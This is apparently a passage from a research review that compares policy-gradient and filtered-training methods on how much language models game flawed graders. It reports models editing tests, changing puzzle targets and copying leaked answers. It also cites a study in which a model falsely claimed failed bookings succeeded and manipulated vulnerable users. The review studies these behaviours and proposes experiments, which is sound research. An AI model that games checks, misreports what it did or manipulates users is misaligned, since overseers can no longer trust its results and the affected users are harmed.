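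PPO did much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing a model family with the policy made almost no difference to the capture index under either method. But they trained every proxy on the same responses, written in equal numbers by all three model families, which may have removed the mismatch.

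*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy generally predicted the quality of the resulting policy better for best-of-*n* than for PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Best-of-*n* uses only the ranking of responses, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for it. Policy gradients also depend on how far apart the rewards are.

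Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses, and a reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Best-of-*n* picks the best one whenever it appears. If the three are equally likely, their advantages are 0.01, 0 and −0.01, so the policy gradient is only a hundredth as large as it would be with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. GRPO would cancel this uniform difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation, but the version of RLOO that Wang and colleagues and Razin and colleagues used doesn't divide by it.

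Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time policy gradients need to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows as *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's responses, averaged over prompts, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times as long. The result holds whether the reward being raised is the proxy or the true one.

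They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO against several proxies, using another reward model as the truth. One proxy ranked every pair of responses as the true reward did but gave them closer scores. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation arises partly because they deliberately included the proxy with accurate rankings but compressed scores.

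For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. High variance therefore speeds up learning at first but doesn't protect against gaming later.

This complicates any test that gives both families the same proxy. If the proxy barely separates the policy's likely responses, a policy-gradient run may appear to game less because it has hardly learned anything. Ranking methods such as best-of-*n* have the advantage of ignoring the size of reward differences, but not all reweighting methods do. Exponential weights depend on that size, so a compressed reward would slow them down too unless developers lowered the temperature.

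A bad choice is hard to detect from the proxy score alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models under best-of-*n* with up to 405 draws. The standard model gave its selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses had the lowest gold scores.

### Selecting responses is not the same as training on them

Most of this evidence has a serious limitation as a test of reweighting. Best-of-*n* selects responses at inference time without changing the model. Filtered fine-tuning and expert iteration change the model, so their results also depend on how the network generalizes.

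Repeated rounds also remove the practical limit on distance. In theory, each exact round of best-of-256 after the first adds about 5.5 nats, so expert iteration could move as far as the least-moved RLOO policy, 112 nats, in about 20 rounds. The gold curves for best-of-*n* stop at 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' work and at about 4.5 in Wang and colleagues', so they don't show what would happen at such distances.

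Studies of iterated RLHF don't fill this gap, because they collect new preference labels and retrain the reward model between rounds, while expert iteration against a fixed proxy never corrects the reward model. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k* and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues' PPO curve gives a total gold score of *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*). Retraining therefore adds *b* *d* log *k*, though the formula must fail for very large *k*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that overoptimization shrinks over the rounds, with diminishing gains.

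*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) provides the closest comparison of the two families in training. It trained models on their own samples with reward-weighted regression, best-of-*n* fine-tuning, REINFORCE and PPO, and tracked a gold reward. In tasks where the gold reward depended only on response length, PPO ended with better results than reward-weighted regression. On a more realistic instruction-following task, sampling more often from the latest policy raised the gold reward under both reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE. But the experiments tested how well each method learns, and did not continue optimizing until the gold reward fell.

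*Back to Basics* (2024) compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring samples. With the same number of samples per prompt, RLOO consistently reached a higher reward. The comparison scored responses with the same reward model that both methods optimized, so the extra reward could come from better responses or from more gaming.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well different methods tolerate samples from an outdated policy, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to measure performance. Best-of-2 fine-tuning, which trains a model on the better of two sampled summaries, lost much of its performance as the samples became older. A method that also lowered the probability of the worse summary lost less.

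Their PPO results bear on one proposed advantage of expert iteration, its infrequent sampling. They varied how often PPO drew new samples, from every update to once every 64 updates. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 256 updates used only four sets of samples, much like expert iteration. With less frequent sampling, PPO improved more slowly, but the relationship between its gold win rate and its KL divergence stayed the same.

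## How much do models exploit graders under each family?

Test suites and answer checkers often have a specific flaw, such as a test file the model can edit, so researchers can count exploits directly instead of inferring them from a second reward model. Most such experiments train with policy gradients, usually GRPO. A few use filtered fine-tuning or something close to it.

### An editable test file

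*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment based on an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One Python file holds the puzzle and another holds the test, and the model returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the exact true reward, which the researchers kept out of training.

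GRPO training led two of eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to exploit the grader. By the end of training, the 3B model did so on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target. The other six models improved at the real task. Each run went through several thousand problems five times with eight responses per problem, so every model wrote more than 100,000 responses. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per response would have appeared at least ten times on average. The six models that didn't learn to exploit the grader either tried exploits less often than that or found a few that GRPO failed to amplify.

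The researchers then put the six through a supervised stage before GRPO. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were exploits, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle.

After this stage, the models still exploited the grader at a rate close to zero, as expected from accurate imitation of such data. GRPO then raised the rate to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. With the same contaminated data, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

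For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed every exploit from the supervised data and repeated the GRPO run. Gaming stayed near zero throughout, and true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

In these runs, imitation roughly preserved a small share of exploits, and policy-gradient training with GRPO in the same environment then multiplied it. That fits the case for reweighting, but o4-mini wrote the imitation data, so the runs don't show what would happen if the models filtered their own samples. No run replaced GRPO with more rounds of filtering, either. Repeated filtering would also reinforce rewriting the tests on puzzles the model can't solve, because a rewritten test passes every puzzle.

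### How the share of exploits in the data matters

Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of exploits while keeping the amount of data fixed. They built supervised training sets of 2,000 solutions each, with 5%, 10% or 20% exploits, then trained three small models on each set and ran GRPO. The models trained on 5% exploits started gaming the reward latest.

| Model | Gaming after GRPO, 5% exploits in the data | Gaming after GRPO, 10% or 20% |
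|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset, which contained nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 solutions. It reached 80% after training on 2,000 solutions that included 100 exploits. The proportion of exploits therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the larger dataset also contained many more honest solutions.

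Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 60% of problems when trained with GRPO alone, but only 19% when it first had a supervised stage with 95% honest solutions. Those solutions may explain the drop, because a model that can already solve most problems earns the reward honestly more often, which leaves fewer groups in which only the exploit succeeds.

The supervised data also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all its exploits, as o4-mini had sometimes done, and almost never changed the target. GRPO amplified a method the model had already learned.

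Gaming also increased on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model classed 3% as exploits for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 38% for the version trained with both stages. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3% after the supervised stage to 17% after GRPO, so the increase in that model came from GRPO.

### Exploits that start below one in a thousand

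An exploit can become dominant from a much lower starting rate. One experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Its grader had the same loophole as the one Zhao and colleagues used, accepting a test function written by the model. The prompt included the test function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. Before training, the model gamed or tried to game the grader in only 0.09% of responses.

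Each training step used 256 responses, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four or five steps. The model began exploiting the loophole regularly after 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, 79% of its responses on held-out problems were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. A model trained without the loophole gamed the reward about 0% of the time.

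A filtered fine-tuning run with Chaudhry's budget of 19,200 responses would contain about 17 attempts at this exploit, so finite sampling would not have kept it out. Exact filtering would then raise the exploit rate to only 0.9% on a problem where the grader accepted 10% of responses, but to 100% on a problem the model never solved honestly.

The same project tested whether models still learn to game the reward under GRPO when exploits are removed from the training batches. With a perfect detector, this screening kept exploits to 0.9% of responses, though that share was slowly rising. Correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in the batches and became more common. Penalizing exploits instead of removing them kept the rate near zero. Like filtering, screening can drop a bad response but can't lower its probability.

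The gap between screening and penalties widened when the detectors made mistakes. The exploit rate rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one failed screening run, the detector eventually discarded more than half the responses, so the exploits it missed had more influence on each update. Negative weights can therefore protect against gaming, but only if some signal separates exploits from correct responses, which the original reward doesn't do.

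EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to game the graders. It trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. Every problem description contained a hint from which the model could in principle work out the flaw. The researchers tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to game the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

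In one run, the gap between the flawed grader and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the responses contributing to that gap were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed. The gap therefore overstates how often the model used the intended exploits, although these buggy programs still count as exploits under the broader definition used here.

Lack of ability explains only part of this resistance. In the group's fine-tuning tests, Qwen3-32B found about 35% of the held-out exploits when asked to look for them, but used fewer than 5% without that request. When a model rarely samples exploits under an ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning, like filtering, has few of them to reinforce.

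### Exploits that start out common

In the language-model experiment of Moya and colleagues, exploits already made up most accepted responses when GRPO began. Each prompt gave a sequence of six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one earlier error, so copying the hint was an exploit.

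The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Exploits, as a share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs moved in the same direction. A second supervised mixture gave the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. The model could learn the task, since correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers added a correction based on checking the true answer for accepted responses.

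Nobody ran an exact pass/fail filter, but if every prompt had the same starting proportions, it would have produced about 44% correct answers and 56% exploits. Correctness would have risen by 13 points under the filter, but it fell by 28 under GRPO. That fall matches the direction predicted by the tabular theory, in which exploits increase relative to correct responses once exploits are the majority. In practice, a neural network fitted to 320 samples might not have preserved the starting ratio of correct answers to exploits, as an exact filter would.

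Exploits don't always displace correct answers, even when they start as most of the accepted responses. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on school mathematics with a grader that checked only the answer's format. Before training, 94.2% of responses had the right format but only 18.3% were correct, so exploits made up about 81% of accepted responses. Exact filtering would have raised accuracy to about 19.4%. The two GRPO runs reached 26.0% and 22.5%, compared with 44.4% for a model trained with an accurate grader.

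The wrong answers in that experiment varied between responses, whereas the copied hint was a single fixed text for each prompt. Policy gradients tend to concentrate probability on the most common accepted response, as the earlier analysis showed. On many school problems, that response may be the correct one. Hou found that taking the most common answer among 32 samples gave 45.5% accuracy, more than twice that of a single sample. This would explain why GRPO did slightly better than exact filtering with the format grader. It would also explain why GRPO did much worse than exact filtering with the copied hint, if exact filtering behaves as predicted.

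Hou also used the flawed graders to select the best of 32 responses from the untrained model. With the format grader, accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 20.9% without selection. When the grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, selection kept 57% of its possible gain, while GRPO kept 91% in one run and 106% in the other. Random mistakes don't consistently favour any kind of response, so they average out over GRPO's many updates, but not in selection, which makes only one choice per problem. This comparison covers only selection at test time, so it can't show how much gaming filtered fine-tuning would produce.

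### What decides whether an exploit takes over?

Under policy gradients, how much a model exploits the grader depends heavily on what it already does. In Countdown-Code, two models that had resisted exploiting the grader did so persistently after a supervised stage that included a few exploits, and removing those exploits prevented this in the one model tested. EleutherAI's Qwen models rarely sampled exploits and rarely learned them. Reweighting is said to offer protection because an exploit must first appear in the model's samples, but the same is true of GRPO.

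However, starting frequency is a poor predictor on its own. The self-written test function spread from 0.09% of responses, while a supervised stage with 1.2% exploits left Llama-3.1-8B almost unaffected. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode problems, using two loopholes and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined the onset of gaming as the first step where at least half the responses were exploits.

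Some models with a higher initial exploit rate took longer to reach onset than models with a lower one. Runs from the same starting policy also diverged when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem. Drawing more responses per problem and moving from easy problems to hard ones both brought gaming on sooner. Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the number of steps before onset by putting the same problems in a better order.

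The effect of problem order makes sense if the spread of an exploit depends as much on a model's chance of solving a problem honestly as on its chance of gaming it. On hard problems, an exploit may be the only success in a group, and GRPO weights a lone success heavily. Moving those problems earlier or later in training can therefore change when the exploit starts to spread. The runs don't isolate this mechanism, though, and an easy-to-hard order also changes how much the model has learned before it reaches the hard problems.

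The same recipe can give different results from one run to the next. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, exploitative and other responses to each problem, and fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. It predicted the median onset for new recipes on the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. With only a few runs per method, variation between runs could easily look like an effect of the method.

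The choice of policy-gradient algorithm also affects how much models exploit the grader. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on a highly exploitable reward. At 2 billion parameters, GRPO gamed the reward far less than the other two. It also learned more slowly, and the paper attributes both effects to the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The ranking of the algorithms changed with model size, so we can't generalize from GRPO to the whole family.

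Comparisons of finished models give broader but weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools and compares related models with different post-training. It found substantially more gaming in models trained with reinforcement learning. But the models they were compared with had not been trained by filtered fine-tuning on the same rewards and samples, so the difference could come from optimizing any reward at all, or from other changes in the models' abilities.

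### Filtered training with a flawed grader

The closest evidence on both families comes from Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer, for example through a fake problem ID in the mathematics set. To detect exploits, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted a response as truly correct only if the model still got the problem right.

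The researchers stopped one copy of each run early, after 10 steps for mathematics and 20 for programming, when the model already used the leak but didn't yet depend on it almost completely. From that checkpoint, they sampled responses to the whole training set and kept those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the checkpoint on a subset of these responses. One subset was chosen at random, so training on it is ordinary filtered fine-tuning. Two others were chosen using detectors meant to remove exploits. The first detector, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short and checks how early the model can give the accepted answer. The second, the researchers' own, groups responses by the parameter changes that training on them would cause.

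The table compares these models with the full RLVR run. The exploit share is the proportion of answers marked correct with the leak that were not truly correct, calculated here from the two accuracies.

| Mathematics | True accuracy | Accuracy with the leak | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 30.5% | 42.0% | 27% |
| Full RLVR run | 5.7% | 67.9% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0% | 45.8% | 30% |
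| Fine-tuned after TRACE | 35.0% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Fine-tuned after gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 45.7% | 19% |

| Programming | True accuracy | Accuracy with the leak | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 19.6% | 49.5% | 60% |
| Full RLVR run | 16.2% | 81.9% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 15.9% | 54.6% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE | 15.4% | 67.2% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned after gradient fingerprints | 23.3% | 32.8% | 29% |

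On mathematics, fine-tuning on a random subset left the exploit share almost unchanged, as expected under exact reweighting. The full RLVR run raised that share to 92% and destroyed most of the model's real ability. Taken alone, this comparison is the strongest experimental support for the idea that filtering limits gaming.

The programming results are less favourable. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning raised the exploit share from 60% to 71% and lowered true accuracy below the starting checkpoint, to about the same level as the full RLVR run. Filtering with TRACE did no better. The drop in true accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9% is only about ten problems in a test set of 271, so much of it could be chance. Accuracy with the leak rose from 49.5% to 67.2% after TRACE, which is harder to attribute to chance.

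Neither comparison matches the two methods on the amount of optimization. In mathematics, filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy with the leak by less than 4 points, while the full RLVR run raised it by 26. With so small a gain on the proxy, the filtered model had little opportunity to game it. Wang and colleagues ran only one round of filtering, starting from a checkpoint that RLVR had produced. More rounds might have kept the share at 30% or increased it, as the single round did for programming.

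A third experiment used multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. The starting checkpoint scored 45.6%, the full run 44.3% and the model fine-tuned on a random subset 48.3%. Filtering with gradient fingerprints raised accuracy to 53.5%. The random subset's gain over the starting checkpoint is about six of the 230 test questions.

The quality of the filter mattered more than whether a filter was used. In mathematics, 88% of responses selected with gradient fingerprints passed the check with a wrong leaked answer, compared with 71% for TRACE. But the gradient-fingerprint filter relied on a strong language model to label a few examples from each group as honest or exploitative. The original grader didn't have this information, so the filter's success doesn't show that reweighting with the original reward is safe.

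### Gaming after a few rounds

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence on repeated rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error. In another, users asking for support gave better ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use.

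The main training method was an iterated form of KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad. Each iteration collected conversations from the latest model, labelled those with especially high or low ratings, and trained on both. The method draws new samples once per round, as expert iteration does, but it also learns from bad examples, as policy gradients do.

The starting model had been trained for safety and behaved well in nearly all the tasks. After only a few iterations, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users' harmful plans. It found these behaviours through ordinary random sampling, which surprised the researchers because the best-rated answers often conflicted directly with the model's safety training.

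In preliminary experiments, a variant of expert iteration gave similar results. Williams and colleagues argue that this is expected because the flaw lies in the feedback, so any method that optimizes that feedback should find the same behaviour. They give no rates for expert iteration alongside this claim, so we can't tell from it whether gaming spread more slowly or less widely than under KTO. The result does show that repeatedly imitating a model's own samples can make serious gaming common, even when the model starts out well behaved. The earlier expert-iteration experiment with GPT-3.5 also found gaming, but it had no policy-gradient run for comparison.

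When only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from their background and manipulate them while treating other users normally. A low average exploit rate does little to protect these vulnerable users. The manipulative reply may be the only one they rate highly, so reweighting could make it dominate for them, just as policy gradients would.

### A matched comparison

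These experiments can't establish which family leads to more gaming. The policy-gradient runs usually have more updates, start from different policies and raise the proxy reward much further. The reweighting runs are short, and the best-documented ones start from a checkpoint trained with RLVR. Any of these differences could explain even a large gap in final exploit rates.

A study of gaming could reuse the design of Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO and filtered fine-tuning, which measured accuracy with a reliable verifier, and substitute a flawed verifier. In Chaudhry's comparison, both methods trained the same base model on the same prompts with the same verifier and, on two of the three prompt sets, the same number of samples. Chaudhry also committed to hypotheses and a success criterion before training.

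Countdown-Code would be a good environment because its true reward is exact and takes little compute. Researchers could give copies of one model supervised training on equally large datasets, with exploits making up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of each. They would then use at least 20,000 samples to measure how often each copy games the grader before further training. The copy trained without exploits would show whether a model discovers one under either family without being shown any, and the others would show how quickly exploits become more common under each family. Copies trained on more exploits would see slightly fewer honest solutions, so researchers would also need to check that all the copies solve puzzles equally well.

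Four training methods would then separate the two main differences between the families.

| Training method | New samples | Negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | every update | yes |
| GRPO without negative weights | every update | no |
| GRPO with large, reused batches | four times in the run | yes |
| Expert iteration | four times in the run | no |

Hou's results suggest that the intermediate methods can learn normally. With an accurate grader, a version of GRPO that reinforced only above-average responses scored about as well as the standard version. Reusing each batch for 32 consecutive updates also did not measurably hurt performance, as long as the algorithm clipped the probability ratios.

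All four methods should use the same prompts in the same order, the same number of responses per prompt and the same total number of samples. They should also give hard and easy prompts the same relative weight, which GRPO's usual scaling of advantages would change. The main comparison should not use a KL penalty for any method. The researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using only the proxy reward, since that is all a developer would normally have.

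The main outcome would be the exploit rate on held-out problems at a given gain in true reward, such as at the first checkpoint where true accuracy has risen by 10 points. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of samples wouldn't be enough, because they may learn at different speeds. The researchers would need to score every checkpoint with the true grader. Hou at first reused the training reward for evaluation, which made the format rate look like an accuracy of nearly 100%.

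Matching runs on true reward could hide the worst failures, because a run that starts exploiting the grader early may never gain the required 10 points and would be left out. The study should also report how many runs under each method reach an exploit rate of 50% before they reach the required gain. The final exploit rate after a fixed number of samples would show what happens when developers keep training.

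Three runs per method would be too few, because exploits tend either to take over a run or to stay rare. Suppose they took over in six of ten GRPO runs and two of ten expert-iteration runs. If both methods were equally prone to gaming, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 17% of the time. The study would need about 23 runs per method at each starting exploit rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 20%. This is feasible with small models, since Deng and colleagues completed 325 runs in about 9,000 GPU-hours.

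Comparing the four methods would help explain any difference between the families. If GRPO led to more gaming only when it drew new samples at every update, the advantage of expert iteration would come from its schedule, and developers could get the same benefit by sampling less often. If removing the negative weights reduced gaming under both schedules, the cause would be how the methods treat failed responses. The researchers could also calculate the exploit share that exact filtering would give on each training prompt. Comparing it with the share after expert iteration would show how much of the theoretical protection holds in a real network.

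## What does the constraint cost in useful learning, and which settings keep it?

A probability cap limits rare correct solutions as much as rare exploits. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, one round of distilled best-of-8 raises its success rate to at most 0.8%. The same limit applies to an equally rare exploit on a prompt the model can't solve. So when a method produces fewer exploits, the reason may be that the model learned less.

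The reward doesn't separate the two cases either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models with GRPO on one problem at a time. Some hard problems improved later performance, but many lowered it, sometimes below the base model's level. The paper suggests that a rare success on a hard problem may come from luck, a shortcut or a fault in the verifier.

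### A controlled comparison

Chaudhry measured the difference in learning with a reliable grader by training Qwen3-4B-Base on an artificial counting task. In one problem, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower median, which is 652.

The easy prompt set contained 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems, where hard meant at most one success in eight. The curated set kept the 73 problems from the mixed set with one to seven successes, the ones GRPO could learn from.

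Filtered fine-tuning used 192 responses per prompt, all drawn from the base model before training, and Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each prompt set. GRPO used a single configuration of 300 updates, with 64 fresh responses per update and no KL penalty. Both methods had three runs per prompt set.

| Accuracy on 300 test problems | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
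|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead, in points | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

The base model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtered fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy. If this method had produced few exploits under a flawed grader, that would have been weak evidence of safety.

GRPO gained most on the hard test problems. The base model solved 29.0% of them and the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, while the GRPO models solved 40.7% to 58.0%. The GRPO models also wrote longer responses and hit the length limit more often, and responses cut off at the limit counted as failures. The GRPO models still led the filtered models by at least 6 points overall when Chaudhry counted every cut-off response from the filtered models as correct.

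GRPO did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the model solved 98.0% before GRPO and 95.7% to 96.7% after it, a difference that could be chance. As in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The filtered data contained few examples of the problems where GRPO gained most. In the mixed set, hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses, about 18 per prompt, compared with 112 for each of the others. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number kept per prompt might narrow the gap. Keeping equal numbers from every prompt with at least one correct response would raise the hard prompts' share of the data from 7% to about 31%, but it would also give any exploits on those prompts the same extra influence.

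Three rounds of expert iteration on the curated prompts raised accuracy to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. This gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's negative weights, its 300 fresh batches instead of three, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples. Curating prompts that GRPO can learn from doesn't explain its lead, since filtered fine-tuning did slightly worse on the curated set than on the mixed one.

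### Why other studies found near parity

Reweighting did better in earlier comparisons. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school mathematics. When the models had first been fine-tuned on written solutions, expert iteration reached 48% accuracy with the smaller model and 53% with the larger on the GSM8K problem set, compared with 46% and 51% for the best versions of PPO. Without that fine-tuning, PPO was about a percentage point ahead on GSM8K, but expert iteration was well ahead on a second problem set, where the smaller model scored 58% with expert iteration and 44% with PPO.

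*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains only on successful responses. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RAFT averaged 52.3% across three mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. Adding the probability ratios and clipping that PPO uses raised RAFT to 56.1%. On a smaller Llama model, this modified RAFT scored 27.6% and GRPO scored 28.4%.

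The results in *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) depend more on the model and task. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on successful responses scored 75.0% on GSM8K, close to GRPO's 78.2%. On an arithmetic game it scored 53.6%, far below GRPO's 71.4%, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained the same way slightly beat GRPO on that game. When training also lowered the probability of failed responses, the Qwen model's score on the game rose to 65.9%. The paper's broader claim that filtered fine-tuning matches GRPO is about this second version, which has negative weights and so isn't a reweighting method in the sense used here.

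Xiong and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues drew new samples far more often than Chaudhry did. At every iteration, Xiong and colleagues drew four responses to each of 1,024 prompts from the latest model, and they had about 860,000 problems to choose from. Samineni and colleagues also sampled from the current model throughout. Chaudhry's filtered models trained for several passes on responses to at most 100 prompts, sampled once or three times. The filtered methods that nearly matched GRPO therefore also had a schedule much like GRPO's, and frequent resampling lets small caps on each round multiply into a large overall cap.

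Frequent resampling can't be the whole explanation, because Havrilla and colleagues matched PPO's performance after only two to five rounds of sampling. They drew 96 responses to each training question in every round, and their runs that started from fine-tuned models used about ten times as many samples as PPO. Using many more prompts and samples may make up for infrequent resampling, but it also gives the model more chances to find an exploit.

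Training only on successes can also slow later learning. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the improved RAFT learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations. Its responses then became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO can neglect rare solutions too. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that, in theorem proving, GRPO mainly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely. The paper's remedy, an extra reward for unlikely successes, would also favour unlikely exploits if the grader accepted them.

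Havrilla and colleagues expected expert iteration to be more vulnerable than PPO to an unreliable reward, which is the opposite of the hypothesis examined here. They noted that PPO has clipping and a KL penalty, whereas expert iteration has "no such protection built in". They based their expectation on PPO's better results in earlier work with learned reward models. Their own experiments didn't test it because they used accurate answer checks.

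### When no sample succeeds

Policy gradients also stall when the model never samples a success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path, and training with a variant of GRPO left its success rate at zero. Three methods designed for such cases did no better. Two of them reward useful intermediate steps, and the third rewards at least one success among several attempts.

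Prakash and Buvanesh also tried judging the intermediate steps with helper models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard problems. This gave the model a non-zero reward for many steps, but its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

The unmodified GRPO variant learned the hard problems when training also included an equal number of easier ones, with five branches of five nodes. Problems with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, were too easy to help on their own, but a mixture of all the sizes worked. The authors suggest that the easier problems taught skills, such as searching a branch and then going back, that made the model likely enough to solve the hard problems for correct solutions to appear in its samples.

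Filtered fine-tuning would face the same barrier, since it would have no samples to keep. The result also shows how either family might get past the barrier through generalization. If a grader had the same flaw on easy and hard problems, a model could learn an exploit on the easy ones and use it on the hard ones in the same way, though this study didn't test that.

### Rounds and the source of the samples

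Training can stop after a few rounds with little loss of learning. *OptProver* (2026), which trains a model to write formal proofs, found the largest gain in the first round of expert iteration and smaller gains in each later one. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, models that had already been fine-tuned stopped improving after two rounds. But each round multiplies the caps on exploits, which lets the model game the reward further. The evidence on learning is measured, while the effect on exploits is derived from the exact theory. Developers need an independent measure of accuracy to decide when to stop, because exploits can keep the proxy reward rising after real progress has ended.

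If the model fits its target exactly, sampling only from the base policy preserves the one-round cap however long fine-tuning lasts. Chaudhry's single-round results show how much learning this can prevent. Sampling from the latest model recovers some of that learning, but the caps then compound over rounds.

Restarting the weights is a separate choice. Havrilla and colleagues sampled from the latest model but began each fine-tuning run from the pretrained one, and found this crucial for the best performance. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) retrains from a base checkpoint when progress stops. This is one of its remedies for the stagnation and loss of variety that training on every success causes. Restarting can therefore help learning, though it doesn't stop the caps from multiplying.

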